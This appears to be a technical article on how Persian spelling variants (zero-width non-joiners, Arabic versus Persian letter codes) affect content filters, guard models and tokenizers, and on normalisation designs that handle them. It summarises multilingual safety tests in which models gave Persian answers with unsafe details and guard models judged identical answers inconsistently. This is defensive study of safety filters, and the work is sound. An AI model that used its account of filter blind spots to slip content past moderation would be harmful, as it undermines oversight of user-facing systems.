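Non-joiners can also produce unwanted matches. Some people write کتابخانه ("library") as کتاب‌خانه, with a non-joiner between "book" and "house". If a program treats the non-joiner as a word boundary, a search for the whole word کتاب will find the second spelling but not the first. This adds a few irrelevant results to a catalogue search, and it could make a filter block a harmless compound because one part of it is on the list.

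A rule against invisible characters would do more damage. Zero-width characters have few uses in English, so a developer might treat them as a sign of tampering. Baktash and colleagues found zero-width non-joiners in 38% of their survey responses, so such a rule would flag more than a third of respondents, many of them for following standard Persian spelling.

Classifiers can also err in both directions. If most of the spam in a classifier's training data came from people with Arabic keyboards, the classifier could learn to treat Arabic codes as evidence of spam and give higher spam scores to anyone whose text contains them.

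*Phonemizing User-Generated Text* (2026) measured how spelling affects a commercial moderation classifier in English, Korean and Vietnamese. The researchers ran it on 18,373 sentences as users had typed them, and again after rewriting them in standard form. The verdict changed for 385 sentences (2.1%). The share of sentences flagged rose from 7.02% to 7.63%, so roughly 250 sentences gained a flag and 135 lost one. These counts don't show which verdicts were right, and they can't be used as a rate for Persian, because the languages differ and rewriting informal text changes far more than a letter's character code.

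### What safety tests in Persian have measured

In January 2026, AI safety institutes and government offices from several countries published a joint test in ten languages, including Persian, which they call Farsi. In *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) gave the same prompts to two models with downloadable weights, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and judged whether the answers were safe and relevant. They report the results as "Model A" and "Model B" without saying which is which.

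Canada's institute ran the Persian part, using 48 prompts about private and sensitive information and 200 about intellectual property and non-violent crime. Microsoft's Bing Translator translated the prompts from English into formal Persian, and a native speaker checked the translations. Running each prompt on two models produced 496 cases. One person assessed the answers, and a third language model judged them separately.

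In 21 cases, the English answer was acceptable but the Persian one was not. In another six, both were unacceptable. Together, these 27 cases make up about 5% of the Persian answers. Most of the 21 Persian answers were broadly safe but contained an unsafe detail. For example, when asked for secret defence information, the models refused in both languages, but the Persian answer ended by recommending popular messaging apps for sharing such information.

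The models did well in Persian by these figures, but the figures are hard to compare with those for other languages. The average share of acceptable answers across languages was 85.1% for Model A and 73.7% for Model B. Those averages include prompts designed to make a model ignore its rules, which produced the worst results, and the Persian part had no such prompts. Acceptable answers could also be weaker in Persian. On denying girls an education, one model's answer was a strong condemnation in English but only mild disagreement in Persian.

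The judging model had more trouble with Persian than these numbers show. Its labels differed from the human ones in 8.9% of the Persian cases, and it missed unsafe details in otherwise safe answers. It also overlooked refusals unless they came at the start. Persian refusals often begin with an explanation, perhaps because a blunt "no" can seem impolite. A guard model that checks Persian answers could have similar trouble, regardless of how the words are spelled.

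The exercise did not test spelling variation. The prompts came from a machine translator, which probably uses the same character codes throughout, and Vij and colleagues point out that native speakers might write to a chatbot much more informally. The exercise also tested models' answers, not input filters. Model B answered 35% of Persian prompts in English, so even an output check would often have had no Persian text to process.

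Mozilla.ai tested guard models more directly in *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*. The researchers wrote 30 questions that might come up in asylum cases, such as how to receive money from relatives in Iran, and translated them into Persian. Three language models answered all 60 versions. Three guard models then checked each answer against a written policy, once with the policy in English and once in Persian. Since the two policies had the same content, the verdicts should have matched.

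One guard model was nearly always consistent. Its score changed by two or more points on a five-point scale in at most two of the 60 cases for any language model. Another's score changed that much in 22 to 32 cases, depending on which model had written the answers. The third gave only yes-or-no verdicts and reversed 6 to 13 of them on average. The consistent guard model was also more lenient than the human assessor and may have given high scores to nearly everything, so it was not necessarily the best. The researchers also found that guard models described statements the answers did not contain, more often when the policy or the answer was in Persian.

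This test is small, and a single Persian speaker provided the human scores, but it shows that a guard model's verdict on the same answer can depend on the form of the text around it. Translating a whole policy is a far larger change than replacing a letter code, so the result doesn't indicate how the same guard models would react to Arabic *yeh*. *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (2026), a follow-up from the same project, argues that guard models get much less scrutiny than the models they protect and announces further tests in English and Persian.

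*Culture Matters in Toxic Language Detection in Persian* (2025) reports results for versions of Llama 3 trained on examples from different languages to classify offensive Persian. In the "hate" category, training on Arabic alone gave an F1 of 81 and Indonesian alone gave 86. Training on both gave 93, and adding Persian examples lowered the score to 91. Arabic shares most of its letters with Persian, while Indonesian uses the Latin alphabet, so a shared script gave no obvious advantage.

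### Which guard models and benchmarks include Persian

Many multilingual safety tools leave Persian out. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, describes several general benchmarks that cover 10 to 17 languages each. In *BABELSAFE*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) based their benchmark on the AI regulations of 13 jurisdictions and wrote the test material directly in each language instead of translating it. Their benchmark includes Arabic and Turkish but not Persian.

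| Guard model or benchmark | Languages | Persian |
|---|---|---|
| SingGuard-NSFA | 133 | included |
| Qwen3Guard | 119 languages and dialects | not among the 13 named in its training data |
| CultureGuard | 9 in training, 20 in testing | not included |
| PolyGuardPrompts | 17 | not included |
| BabelSafe | 13 settings, two of them French | not included |
| FanarGuard | Arabic and English | not included |

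A guard model that supports many languages may have had little training in most of them. Qwen3Guard's developers trained it on about 1.19 million examples, nearly half of them in Chinese or English. The languages they don't name make up 5.64%, or about 67,000 examples. If Persian is one of these, it accounts for only part of that portion. CREST aims to cover 100 languages after training on 13, relying on similarities between languages. This can work, as Joshi and colleagues found that their guard model performed comparably in languages it had not trained on, but Persian was not one of those they tested.

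SingGuard-NSFA clearly includes Persian, but it checks only for threats to AI agents, such as attempts to steal passwords or run harmful code, and not for violent or sexual content. It may also contain little Persian. One of its three benchmarks has 3,435 samples, based on 562 English prompts. The developers translated every prompt into Chinese and into one of 11 other widely used languages, which leaves about 1,750 samples for the remaining 120 languages, or around 15 each if they are evenly spread. A separate Persian score from so few samples would be very imprecise.

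Some benchmarks are specific to Persian. *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* (2026) lists ELAB, which covers alignment and safety, and *PBBQ* (2025) measures social bias. Both evaluate language models, not the filters in front of them.

Safety data can also cover a language without covering the ways people type it. Much of the multilingual data is machine-translated, including the data for Qwen3Guard's additional languages and part of SingGuard-NSFA's test material. Translated Persian probably contains few Arabic character codes and uses non-joiners fairly consistently, so a guard model could score well on it without ever receiving the kind of text an Arabic keyboard produces. No published study appears to have given a guard model the same Persian prompts in different spellings and compared its verdicts, so how often spelling changes the verdict is unknown.

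## Normalising text before it is checked, and what that costs

A developer who wants a filter to recognise كتاب and کتاب ("book") as the same word can rewrite the text, compare texts less strictly, or train the filter on both spellings. The table shows what five remedies do to four stored words: کارها ("tasks") with a non-joiner that doesn't change how it looks, the correctly spelled نامه‌ای (*nāmei*, "a letter"), کتاب with an Arabic *kāf*, and میخواهم ("I want") without its non-joiner.

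| Remedy | کار‌ها | نامه‌ای | كتاب | میخواهم |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete every zero-width character | deletes the non-joiner | turns it into "names of" | no change | no change |
| Keep non-joiners only where they affect joining | deletes the non-joiner | no change | no change | no change |
| Merge letter variants by language | no change | no change | corrects the *kāf* | no change |
| Restore missing non-joiners | depends on the training text | usually no change | no change | usually adds the non-joiner |
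| Train the filter on varied spellings | no change | no change | no change | no change |

The last remedy retrains the filter instead of changing the text, so it can't damage anyone's spelling. But the Arabic classifiers that Alajmi and colleagues retrained improved only partly, and a filter can still fail on spellings missing from its training examples. Developers also have to repeat the training for every new filter, whereas one normaliser can work with all of them.

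### Deleting zero-width characters

Deleting every zero-width character takes one line of code and makes می‌خواهم match میخواهم. It also removes the kind of stray characters that made Altıntaş and colleagues' models less accurate. But without its non-joiner, نامه‌ای becomes نامهای, which means "names of". The example comes from the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), a standard for detecting deceptive text. The original spelling was unambiguous, though a model may still work out the intended word from the context.

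Deleting the zero-width joiner also does harm. The abbreviation for Islamic dates, ه‍, turns back into a lookalike of the digit five.

A gentler rule deletes a non-joiner only where it doesn't affect joining. The Consortium's rule for cursive scripts accepts the character only in this sequence:

1. a letter that can join to the next one, with or without vowel marks
2. the non-joiner
3. a letter that can join to the previous one

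The zero-width non-joiner in گرگ‌ها ("wolves") stops گ from connecting to ه, so deleting it changes how the word looks. A program can delete it from کار‌ها ("tasks") without changing the word's appearance, because ر never connects to the letter after it. The same is true at the end of a word, where there is no following letter to connect to.

The rule became slightly stricter in 2026. The previous version, in the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025), also allowed vowel marks between the non-joiner and the next letter. The stricter rule is reasonable for its intended purpose of approving names such as usernames. The older rule is safer for cleaning ordinary text, because a non-joiner followed by a vowel mark still keeps the letters apart, and deleting it would visibly change the word.

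### One word through a normaliser

Suppose a message contains کتاب‌هایی ("some books") with Arabic codes for *kāf* and *ye* and a stray non-joiner at the end. The stored sequence is U+0643, U+062A, U+0627, U+0628, U+200C, U+0647, U+0627, U+064A, U+064A, U+200C. The steps below follow the order Gutkin and colleagues use (NFC, then visual normalisation, then reading normalisation) and add two steps for the non-joiner.

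| Step | Change to the stored word | Characters left | Visible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. NFC | none | 10 | none |
| 2. Visual normalisation | U+0643 becomes U+06A9; the first U+064A becomes U+06CC | 10 | none |
| 3. Joining check | deletes the last U+200C and keeps the other | 9 | none |
| 4. Reading normalisation | the remaining U+064A becomes U+06CC | 9 | two dots disappear |
| 5. Comparison key | deletes the remaining U+200C | 8 | ب joins ه |

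After step 4, the word has its standard spelling. Step 5 produces a version only for matching, which no reader should see.

Gutkin and colleagues' software replaces both *yehs* in the reading step. A developer who replaces the first one earlier, where the change is invisible, can stop after step 3 with text that looks as the writer typed it.

The order of the steps matters in words such as کوچک‌تر ("smaller"). The second *kāf* is in the middle of the word but takes its final shape because a non-joiner follows it. If it has the Arabic code, a visual normalisation rule that checks only the letter's position in the word would replace it, and a reader would see the letter change. If the program deletes the non-joiner first, the *kāf* joins the next letter and the two codes look the same, but the word loses its standard spelling. A visual rule should therefore check a letter's shape as well as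 its position.

### Checking a copy and keeping the original

A filter doesn't need to alter the user's text to compare it. One design keeps three versions of each message:

1. The original, exactly as the user typed it, for storage and display.
2. A lightly normalised version, produced by steps 1 to 3 above, for the classifier or guard model and for the language model.
3. A comparison key, produced by all five steps, for matching against lists of words.

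The program has to convert the entries on the list to keys using the same steps. It should also record where in the original text each part of a key came from, so that if a key matches by mistake, a moderator or a second program can see what the user wrote.

The filter and the language model should receive the same text because a result for one version may not hold for another. If a program deletes non-joiners only for the filter, the filter may classify a sentence about "names of" something while the model responds to one about "a letter". If a program cleans the text only for the model, the filter still has to process the spellings that were corrected for the model. Classifiers also work best on text like their training data, so developers should apply the same light normalisation to that data before training.

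Sometimes the model needs the original text. A user may ask why two spellings of a name don't match, or paste a passage of Arabic that should keep its Arabic letters. Doctor and colleagues note that reading normalisation may be undesirable where the appearance of the text matters. In such cases, the filter can check both the original and the normalised version. This roughly doubles the compute a guard model uses and adds some false alarms. If each check wrongly flags 1% of messages, the two together wrongly flag between 1% and 2%, depending on how often they wrongly flag the same messages.

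### How Unicode compares lookalikes

*Unicode Security Mechanisms* (Unicode Technical Standard 39, version 18.0, August 2026) offers a ready-made way to compare lookalikes. It deals with identifiers, strings such as usernames and web addresses that refer to one particular thing. Its data file assigns characters a prototype, one or more standard symbols that they resemble. For example, the prototype of œ is *o* followed by *e*. A character that isn't in the file is its own prototype.

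To compare two strings, a program turns each into a "skeleton". It first puts the characters in the order in which they appear on screen, which matters when a string mixes Persian with English. It then takes four steps:

1. It converts the string to NFD, which splits characters into letters and marks.
2. It deletes characters that are normally invisible, including the non-joiner.
3. It replaces every remaining character with its prototype.
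4. It applies NFD again.

Two strings are confusable under the standard if their skeletons are identical. The first step makes the two encodings of آب ("water") identical, and the second does the same for کارها with and without a non-joiner. The Persian and Arabic *kāfs* match only if they have the same prototype in the data file.

The second step deletes non-joiners even where they change a word's appearance, so نامه‌ای and نامهای have the same skeleton despite their different meanings.

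For this reason alone, a skeleton would be a poor replacement for the original text. A prototype may also be a letter that the language doesn't use. The Unicode Consortium says skeletons are not for display and compares them to hash codes, which are short values used to compare data quickly. The mappings can change between Unicode versions, so a program that stores skeletons must recompute them after an update.

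The method also treats resemblance as transitive, so if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. If the data linked Persian *ye* to both Arabic *yeh* and *alef maksura*, all three letters would match everywhere. The Consortium acknowledges that the test may be too inclusive. Measuring how closely characters resemble each other would be more precise but would need much more computation and more detailed data.

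A skeleton works well for checking whether a new username resembles an existing one. A message filter can also use skeletons to flag words that need a closer look, but a match is weak evidence that two Persian words are the same.

### Domain names as a precedent

The people who write the rules for internet addresses have faced the same trade-off since at least 2008, when Alireza Saleh asked on a mailing list which rule would govern the non-joiner in addresses with letters beyond the English alphabet. Hoffman (2008) replied in *ZWNJ and CONTEXT* with a draft rule that allowed the character only between two characters of the same script, and only in scripts where it significantly changes how characters look.

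The final rule, from a 2010 standard, is more exact. *RFC Errata* (2012), the RFC Editor's page of corrections to internet standards, quotes it. The rule forbids the non-joiner except in two cases. The first is in scripts, mainly Indic, that have a sign for cancelling a vowel. The second is when the letter before the non-joiner can join forward and the letter after it can join backward, with or without marks in between. An address may therefore contain نامه‌ای but not کار‌ها. The 2025 version of the Unicode standard has the same test, and any name that passes the stricter 2026 version also passes this one.

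ICANN deals with lookalike letters separately. Kimoto (2015), in *Proposal for Arabic Script Root Zone LGR*, announced a set of rules for top-level names developed by a task force from the Arabic-script community. ICANN's *Root Zone LGR Project* describes a two-stage process. First, a panel from the community that uses the script proposes which characters to allow and which to treat as variants. A second panel then considers security and conflicts with other scripts, and combines the proposals.

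The Unicode standard describes how a registry can use such variants. The registry accepts either of two names that differ only by a variant, but the first one registered blocks the other. It keeps the owner's spelling and compares names using a separate form, which ICANN's rules call the "index variant" and the Unicode Consortium treats as the equivalent of a skeleton. A filter that keeps the original message and compares a key has the same design.

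A registry can use broader variant sets than a filter, though, because an applicant who can't have one name can choose another. A filter processes whole sentences, and writers can't be expected to avoid ordinary words just because those words resemble something on a list.

### What merging variants does for language models

Doctor and colleagues tested whether normalisation improves models in eight languages that use the Arabic script, none of them Persian. For each language, they trained simple models that predict the next word from the previous one to four words, using either the original Wikipedia text or the same text after full reading normalisation. They compared the two across 100 random divisions into training and test data.

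They measured cross-entropy, the average number of bits a model needs to identify the next word, so lower is better. They also trained models to translate four of the languages into English and scored them with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The table gives BLEU scores before and after normalisation, first for separate models and then for one model trained on all four languages.

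| Language | Distinct words changed | Reduction in cross-entropy | BLEU, separate models | BLEU, shared model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malay | 12.9% | 2.9–3.5% | not tested | not tested |
| Sindhi | 26.6% | 1.1–1.3% | 15.4 to 15.6 | 14.6 to 15.7 |
| Sorani Kurdish | 8.5% | 0.4–0.5% | 10.7 to 15.6 | 13.0 to 18.5 |
| South Azerbaijani | 3.3% | 0.3–0.4% | not tested | not tested |
| Uyghur | 5.2% | 0.2–0.4% | 10.0 to 10.0 | 15.3 to 17.0 |
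| Punjabi | 1.9% | about 0.2% | not tested | not tested |
| Urdu | 0.5% | about 0.1% | 13.4 to 13.9 | 11.2 to 12.3 |
| Kashmiri | 4.6% | not significant | not tested | not tested |

The gains in word prediction are small but consistent, and tend to be larger where normalisation changed more words. They come from cleaner training data. The experiment did not test the effect of cleaning what a user types, because the researchers put every sentence that normalisation would change into the training data. The test sentences therefore needed no correction and were the same for both models.

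Malay benefited most, possibly from visual normalisation alone, which leaves the text looking the same. Gutkin and colleagues report that the software's reading step makes no changes to Malay because they found too few examples to write rules from, although they also list Malay among the languages with a rule for *yeh*.

The translation results need more caution. Kurdish improved by about five points, but only 329 of its 2,000 test sentences were in Arabic script, and the training data mixed several dialects and both scripts. It is hard to see how normalising so few sentences could raise the overall score that much. The significance tests resampled the test sentences, so they don't account for chance differences between training runs. Among the separate models, Sindhi and Urdu improved significantly on some measures and Uyghur on none. With the shared model, all four languages improved significantly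 on all three measures.

These translation models also worked with whole words, and their vocabularies held only the 50,000 most common ones in each language. A rare spelling could easily fall outside that list, and the model would lose the word entirely. Current models split words into smaller tokens, so they probably gain less from normalisation.

*AraToken* (Kashirskiy, Lipinski and Makarov, 2025) describes an Arabic tokenizer with built-in normalisation. It applies NFKC, replaces four variants of the letter *alef* with the plain letter, converts Arabic digits and punctuation to Western ones, and removes the stroke that typesetters use to stretch words. With the Unigram method, normalisation reduced the average number of tokens per word from 1.311 to 1.199, or 8.5%. The paper's summary gives the reduction as 18%, but the two figures quoted there, 1.35 and 1.199, differ by only 11%.

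Part of the 8.5% may come from vocabulary size. The researchers describe a target of 80,000 tokens for the basic tokenizers and 150,000 for the normalised ones. When they cut the normalised vocabulary to 76,000, the average was 1.229 tokens per word, about 6% lower than with the unnormalised tokenizer.

Merging the *alef* variants reduced the number of tokens but did not improve the model's predictions. Kashirskiy and colleagues added their Arabic tokens to a small Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and trained it briefly. Its final loss, a measure of prediction error, was 3.03 with the variants merged and 2.43 with them kept. The two versions predicted different sets of tokens, so their losses are not strictly comparable, but the difference in tokens per word is probably too small to explain a gap of about 25%. The researchers conclude that the variants carry useful information. They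 tested only this model and did not measure its performance on tasks such as answering questions.

The same *alef* rule would damage Persian, since it turns آب into اب. Merging the two codes for *kāf* would not, because in Persian they never distinguish one word from another. The *AraToken* result therefore supports choosing carefully which letters to merge, rather than leaving every variant in place.

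### Restoring missing non-joiners

In *PerSpaCor*, Ebrahimkhani and Ansari (2025) trained BERT-type models to restore missing spaces and non-joiners. They corrected about 12.7 million words of edited Persian to match the Academy's 2015 spelling rules, then removed every space and non-joiner. They trained the models to predict whether each remaining character should be followed by a space, a non-joiner or nothing.

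A second test combined the model's prediction with the user's own spacing, weighted equally. The table shows the best model's F1 scores, out of 100.

| What follows the character | Model alone | Model and user's spacing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.6 | 99.7 |
| Space | 98.9 | 99.3 |
| Non-joiner | 93.3 | 96.2 |
| Average | 97.3 | 98.4 |

The average understates how hard the non-joiner is to handle. The texts contain about two non-joiners per sentence, so by these figures the model alone would miss one and wrongly insert one roughly every seven or eight sentences.

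The improvement from the user's spacing may also be smaller in practice. The researchers simulated a careless typist by randomly changing 10% of spaces and 40% of non-joiners, but real mistakes follow patterns. Someone who doesn't know the keyboard shortcut may leave out every non-joiner, and their spacing would then mislead the model wherever one should appear. Doostmohammadi and colleagues achieved an average F1 of 92.4 with an earlier BERT model on their 500 difficult sentences from real websites, but the tests are too different for a direct comparison.

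A multilingual BERT model (mBERT) was the best starting point for the new programs, even though two of the alternatives were Persian models designed to handle the non-joiner. mBERT's usual weakness with this character doesn't matter because the non-joiner appears only in the programs' output, never in their input.

Many Persian tools repair spacing with rules and word lists. *A Framework for Evaluating Word Boundary Detection in Persian Tokenizers* (Karimi Manesh and Shamsfard, 2024) tested six such tools and two language models on 1,010 difficult expressions. Their F1 scores ranged from 31 to 75, and none handled every kind of problem.

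The best tool, STeP-1, correctly treated 97% of plurals with an extra space as single words. When a space was missing, it separated 81% of the words in strings like مادرمن ("my mother"), where the letters at the word boundary don't join, but only 8% in strings like هوشمصنوعی ("artificial intelligence"), where they do. ParsBERT scored above 80% on both, though its tokenizer splits unfamiliar strings anyway.

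Some spellings are ambiguous without more context. Karimi Manesh and Shamsfard point out that می can be the verb prefix *mi-* or the word *mey*, "wine". The phrase می خورد, with a space, could be a careless spelling of می‌خورد ("eats") or a correct spelling of "drank wine". A program that always attaches می to the verb as a prefix would change "drank wine" to "eats".

A filter that matches words on a list doesn't need restoration, because deleting non-joiners from both the list's key and the message's key makes می‌خواهم and میخواهم match without guessing. Restoration is more useful for preparing training data or for a guard model that learned mostly from well-edited Persian. It could also improve what language models write. Ebrahimkhani and Ansari observe that these models often reproduce spacing errors from the web pages they trained on.

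### Other languages, short texts and false alarms

Rules that suit Persian can damage other languages. Doctor and colleagues explain that Uyghur uses Arabic *yeh* for the consonant *y* and *alef maksura* for the vowel *i*, so a program that turns both into Persian *ye* would merge a consonant with a vowel. It would also merge the Arabic words علي and على. Urdu has two forms of *he* that distinguish کہا ("said") from کھا ("eat"), and replacing both with the Persian letter would make these words identical. Sorani Kurdish adds a small *v* above two letters to write the vowels *o* and *e*, and a broad lookalike rule could drop that mark.

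A developer can avoid most of this damage by choosing rules for each language and using the stronger ones only to make keys for comparison. A wrong rule may then cause a false match, but it won't corrupt the original text.

A program has to know the language of a text to choose the rules. Gutkin and colleagues found that many web pages in these languages mix several of them within a sentence, so the program would have to identify the language of individual words. It couldn't do that for a message that consists only of علی, which could be the Persian name Ali or the Arabic preposition for "on" typed on a Persian keyboard.

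Comparison keys reduce this problem. When text is for reading, the program must decide whether to change Arabic *yeh* to Persian *ye* or the reverse. For a key, either direction works, provided that the program treats the list and the message alike. The language matters only for deciding which letters to merge. If the language is uncertain, the program can make a key for each plausible language and compare them all, but this produces more false matches.

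Broad merging produces false matches. With non-joiners deleted, a search for نامه‌ای ("a letter") also finds نامهای ("names of"). The Unicode Consortium warns that its test for words that resemble a word in another script is likely to flag many legitimate Latin and Cyrillic words. A Persian filter can limit the problem by merging only what Persian needs, mainly the variants of *kāf*, *ye* and the digits, plus the non-joiner. It can also examine the original message when keys match, instead of blocking it immediately. This takes extra time only for messages that match.

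A filter that treated every zero-width character as suspicious would flag almost any page of properly written Persian. Even so, Unicode's default rules for identifiers have excluded both joining characters since version 15.0, and its rules for the part of an email address before the @ sign also forbid them. According to the standard, a complete ban makes it impossible to write some common words correctly in an identifier. Developers are allowed to add the characters back under the joining rule.

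A contributor to an internet standards mailing list argued more forcefully, in a discussion called *CONTEXTJ in TLD DNS-Labels*, that the non-joiner is as necessary to the Arabic script as the joining of letters, and that anyone who believes it causes unusual confusion should have to demonstrate it. The joining rule addresses much of the concern about confusion, because it removes the non-joiners that a reader can't see. But a filter should not treat a non-joiner that fails the rule as a sign of bad intent, because a careful writer who separates every plural ending will type کار‌ها, where the non-joiner fails it.
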